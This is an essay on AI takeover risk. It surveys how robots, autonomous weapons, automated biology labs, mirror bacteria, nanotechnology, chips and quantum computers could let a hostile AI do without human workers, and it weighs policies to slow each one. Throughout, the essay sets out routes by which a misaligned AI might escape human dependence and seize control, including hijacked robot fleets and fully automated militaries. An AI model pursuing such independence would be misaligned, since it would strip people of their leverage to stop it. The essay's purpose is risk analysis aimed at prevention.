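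AI could make the robots multiply much faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, predicts that AI will begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that it could double in about a year with today's hardware and plenty of AI to run it. Forethought made this estimate by comparing the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves, so it could easily be wrong by several times.

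In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry that a single software update could make millions of robots obey an enemy, whether a foreign state or a misaligned AI. They accept that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings. Robots could do dangerous work, care for old people and make goods cheap enough to end most poverty.

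They prefer specialised robots to general ones, since a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. They also suggest keeping AGI out of robots' control systems and allowing updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. These rules would be easy to introduce now but hard to introduce once the robots are in people's homes. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who have founded a research organisation for the safety of AI in physical machines, warn that AI with a body may also be much harder to shut down.

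### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves would let a hostile AI try to seize a country by force without relying on soldiers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

The hardware for such weapons already exists in large numbers. Ukraine made well over a million drones in 2024, though human pilots flew most of them. Software that finishes the attack when jamming cuts the pilot's signal would need little further development to work without a pilot at all. Governments want these weapons because they keep soldiers out of danger and help a small army hold off a large one.

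António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a binding treaty against weapons that kill without human control, and set 2026 as the target date. Such a treaty would be worth having even if AI never turned hostile, because a would-be dictator could use the same weapons. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes a future without such limits, in which every country relies on a fully automated military once AI and robots outperform people at every physical task, and AI could take over trivially if it wanted to.

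### Automated biology laboratories

Automated laboratories would let an AI make a pathogen without hiring people or tricking them into helping. Customers send instructions over the internet, and machines mix the samples and measure the results. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used such a laboratory to test more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

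The same laboratories could speed up vaccines and drugs, the slowest of the four parts of Andrew Snyder-Beattie's plan for pandemics. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that faster biology is dangerous anyway. Nobody today knows how to make a disease that would kill everyone. If AI makes a century of progress in biology happen in a decade, somebody may know how by 2036. General knowledge of biology would be enough, so this could happen even if every AI refuses to help with weapons.

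One reader replied that this assumes AI will speed up the biology but not the work of controlling it. In computer security, defenders with even a short lead can fix the flaws that a new AI would find. Another reader doubted that biology works the same way, since defenders might have to protect all life on Earth. The second reader's argument is stronger for medicine, but not for masks and air filters, which require no new biology.

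Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could ban fully automatic operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials if the benefits don't justify the risk. This is narrower than stopping all laboratory automation, which hardly anyone proposes. A laboratory could keep nearly all of its speed if a biologist had to approve only the few orders that its screening software flagged.

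### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same version of each. James Smith told 80,000 Hours that DNA has twisted to the right since the common ancestor of everything alive, about 4 billion years ago. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) says in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

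Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because other living things might not recognise them. Parts of the immune system detect a bacterium by fitting against its molecules, as a glove fits one hand, and they might not fit a mirror version. Antibodies wouldn't work against mirror bacteria, according to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. The immune systems of crops and wild plants have the same weakness. The viruses and single-celled predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either, so mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water. They would have to live on nutrients that have no handedness or the right handedness, which are relatively scarce, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that a lack of predators might let them expand anyway. All of this is inferred from ordinary biology, because no mirror bacterium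 exists to test, and an experiment that settled the matter could also cause the disaster.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. No research group is known to be trying now, though the European Union, the United States and China all funded projects, some as recently as 2019. Chemists still study individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and could make good drugs, but those benefits don't require a living mirror cell.

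Since the warning, the National Academies have held a workshop, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief has called for international limits well before mirror life becomes possible. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the warning, was planning further meetings with African science academies and the National University of Singapore, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still lists laws and treaties among the things the United States should pursue.

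Existing biodefence would do little against mirror bacteria. Respirators protect people's lungs only while they wear them, and people in sealed houses would still need food from unprotected crops. Chemists could make mirror versions of some antibiotics, which might keep patients alive, but nobody could treat every farm and forest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects that attempts to contain the bacteria would probably fail. Kalra and colleagues therefore put prevention first and treat countermeasures as a limited fallback.

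Mirror bacteria wouldn't make an AI less dependent on people, because they don't provide labour. But an AI that needs human workers has a strong reason not to release them, just as a government has a strong reason not to kill its own population and crops. A self-sufficient AI would not have this reason, because it would need neither people nor food. If AI made the relevant research ten times faster, mirror bacteria would be one to three years away instead of 10 to 30, although growing and testing cells would probably make the speedup smaller.

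### Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects to an exact design, atom by atom. IBM researchers first arranged individual atoms with a microscope in 1989, but moving atoms one at a time is too slow for manufacturing. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, and placing them at one a second would take more than a million billion years.

Nanotechnology would matter only if tiny machines could build more tiny machines. If each machine copied itself every day, one would become a billion in a month. Forethought treats this as the last stage of industrial growth and bases its maximum speed on how fast animal populations grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. An AI with such machines could replace mines, factories and chip plants without building large numbers of humanoid robots. The machines could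 make cheap materials and medicines for people, but they could also make the nanobot weapons that Nick Bostrom warned about in 2002.

No laboratory is close to a general-purpose version, so slowing the field today would change little. AI itself is the more likely route to one. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots by directing people in laboratories to develop microscopic, partly biological machines. She finds it hard to put a very low probability on this, while Lee expects such a discovery could take decades. If Cotra is right, slowing robotics would protect people for less time than it seems.

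### Chips and energy

AI depends on people most for chip-making. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a supply chain in which the Dutch company ASML makes the essential printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced chips, a few Korean and American firms supply the memory, and Nvidia designs the leading processors. If any of them stopped, the others could not easily replace it.

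Much of the knowledge needed to make chips is in workers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will train AI to do these jobs because AI firms already want more chips than TSMC can make. Her answer is persuasive, so the automation of chip factories deserves more attention than the price of chips.

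Cheaper chips have contributed less to AI's growth than increased spending has. The computing power that AI gets for a dollar doubles about every two years, which means it grows about 1.4 times a year. But the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The remaining factor of about 3.2 comes mostly from companies spending more. A government that wanted to slow AI would therefore achieve more by limiting how many chips a company may use than by holding back chip technology, which is also used in phones and hospital scanners.

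Forethought recommends spreading chip factories and data centres across democratic countries so that no one company or state controls them. This would guard against a human dictator, but it would also give a hostile AI more places to get chips and leave the workers at any one factory less able to stop it.

Forethought thinks AI training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stop them, so cheap power would raise a limit that AI hasn't reached yet. Hardly anyone wants to slow clean energy for this reason, given what it could do for poor countries and the climate. Mohseni describes a more distant danger, taken from the economics writer Noah Smith. If owners of AI can always turn more energy into more computing, it could become profitable for them to outbid people for the energy they need to grow food. Power sources that nobody can switch off, such as the sunlight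 that would run data centres in orbit, are a more immediate problem.

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could forge the digital signatures that protect software updates and commands. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take slightly fewer than a million qubits (the quantum version of bits) running for under a week. His 2019 estimate was 20 million. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 qubits.

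Quantum computers will threaten encryption only until everyone has switched to methods they can't break. If the computers came five years sooner, more systems would still be using the old methods. An AI might not need to wait for them, since AI has already found weaknesses in some of today's cryptography. Quantum computers also don't do any of the physical work for which an AI needs people. Their main civilian use would be simulating molecules, for example to design better batteries. Governments have focused on replacing the old encryption, which is a better use of their effort than slowing the development of quantum computers.

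### Would slower robots only make the shock worse?

The main objection to slowing any of these technologies is that AI would keep improving in the meantime. A superintelligence could then arrive with few robots to control and a great deal of ability it could use as soon as somebody built more. In Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario, as Rodriguez describes it, superintelligences would start by steering today's best robots to weld and build, or by coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs on their phones. Whoever did this first would gain a huge economic and military advantage, so governments would rush to do it.

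*Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?* asks whether people would be safer if robots became common before AGI, and reports finding almost no discussion of the question. It suggests that robots could give an AI a ready-made workforce, or could add almost nothing to the risk because a superintelligence would have so many other ways to take over.

Forethought's figures allow a rough test. Suppose an AI needs 50 million capable robots to do without people. In one world they already exist when AGI arrives, and in the other there are only 100,000. The second world needs a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. The first doubling takes a year, and Forethought expects the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings. If it doubles after every three, the nine doublings take:

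3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 5.25 years

It would take two years at one end of Forethought's range and seven at the other. At the million robots a month that *AI 2027* forecasts, it would take about four. *The Autofac Era* expects AI to be able to automate nearly all physical labour only one to two years after mental labour.

The objection is right that robots would multiply very fast in the second world, but the AI would still become independent years later than in the first. Robot numbers might also grow fairly gradually at first, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes. During those years people could still stop work if they discovered that the AI was hostile. If they had, for illustration, a 10% chance each year of discovering and stopping it, their chance would be 19% over two years, 42% over five and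 a quarter, and 52% over seven.

To make up for this, the world with early robots would have to be much better adapted to them, and in some ways it might be. Regulators would have learned from small accidents with weak AI what to forbid, and manufacturers would have had years to make robots difficult to hijack. This would help most against hackers, and much less against an AI like the one in *AI 2027*, which officials trust to run the robots. People in that world would also have lost skills. Vermeer and colleagues warn that after a robot attack there might be too few trained people left to repair the damage.

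On balance, early general-purpose robots would leave people more exposed to a hostile AI, unless the AI is so capable that it doesn't need the robots. Specialised robots would be less dangerous because AI would still depend on many human workers. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs with simple machines and to hire people for the remaining tasks, such as carrying parts to a robot arm bolted to the floor. If AI now needs 30 million workers, 99% automation would still leave it needing 300,000, far too many to recruit in secret. Specialised robots would therefore give people most of the cheap goods while letting them keep most of their leverage over AI.

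Robot factories could also make defensive equipment, which would help with a job as large as fitting every building with air filters. But this is only a weak reason to speed up general-purpose robots, because factories can make masks and filters without humanoid robots.

### When is it worth holding back alone?

If only one country slows a technology, the work may just move elsewhere. Whether that matters depends on who gains from the technology and whether it is dangerous without a hostile AI.

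| Technology | People an AI would need less | Danger if no AI turned hostile | If one country held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots | Manual workers | Mostly hacking | Production would move abroad |
| Autonomous weapons | Soldiers | High, from wars and coups | Rivals would gain an advantage |
| Automated laboratories | Technicians | High, from human attackers | Some customers would go elsewhere |
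| Mirror bacteria | Nobody | Extreme, even from an accident | It would lose almost nothing |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Nearly all industrial workers | Extreme if the machines copy themselves | Little would change yet |
| Chips and energy | Chip workers, if factories are automated | Low | Companies would build elsewhere |
| Quantum computers | Nobody | Moderate until encryption changes | Rivals might read its secrets first |

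Robots are the hardest case because most of their danger, but not most of their benefit, comes from combining them with AI. Many leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese. If the United States banned such robots, Americans might later buy them from China, with software that Beijing could influence. Vermeer and colleagues therefore prefer security rules that apply to every robot sold in the country, including foreign ones. Such rules wouldn't simply shift the danger to imported robots.

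Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise never to make mirror bacteria, even if it suspects that another country is trying to. The bacteria would be useless as a weapon because nobody could control where they spread, so a country that made them in response would only add to the danger. Kalra and colleagues also advise against secrecy, which could convince rivals that a race had begun.

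A letter in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology) objects that agreed stopping points for honest researchers do not constrain someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. They would not constrain a hostile AI either, and it could read everything the researchers had published before they stopped. An agreement would therefore protect people best if it stopped the work early, while there were still many difficult steps that an AI would need people to carry out.
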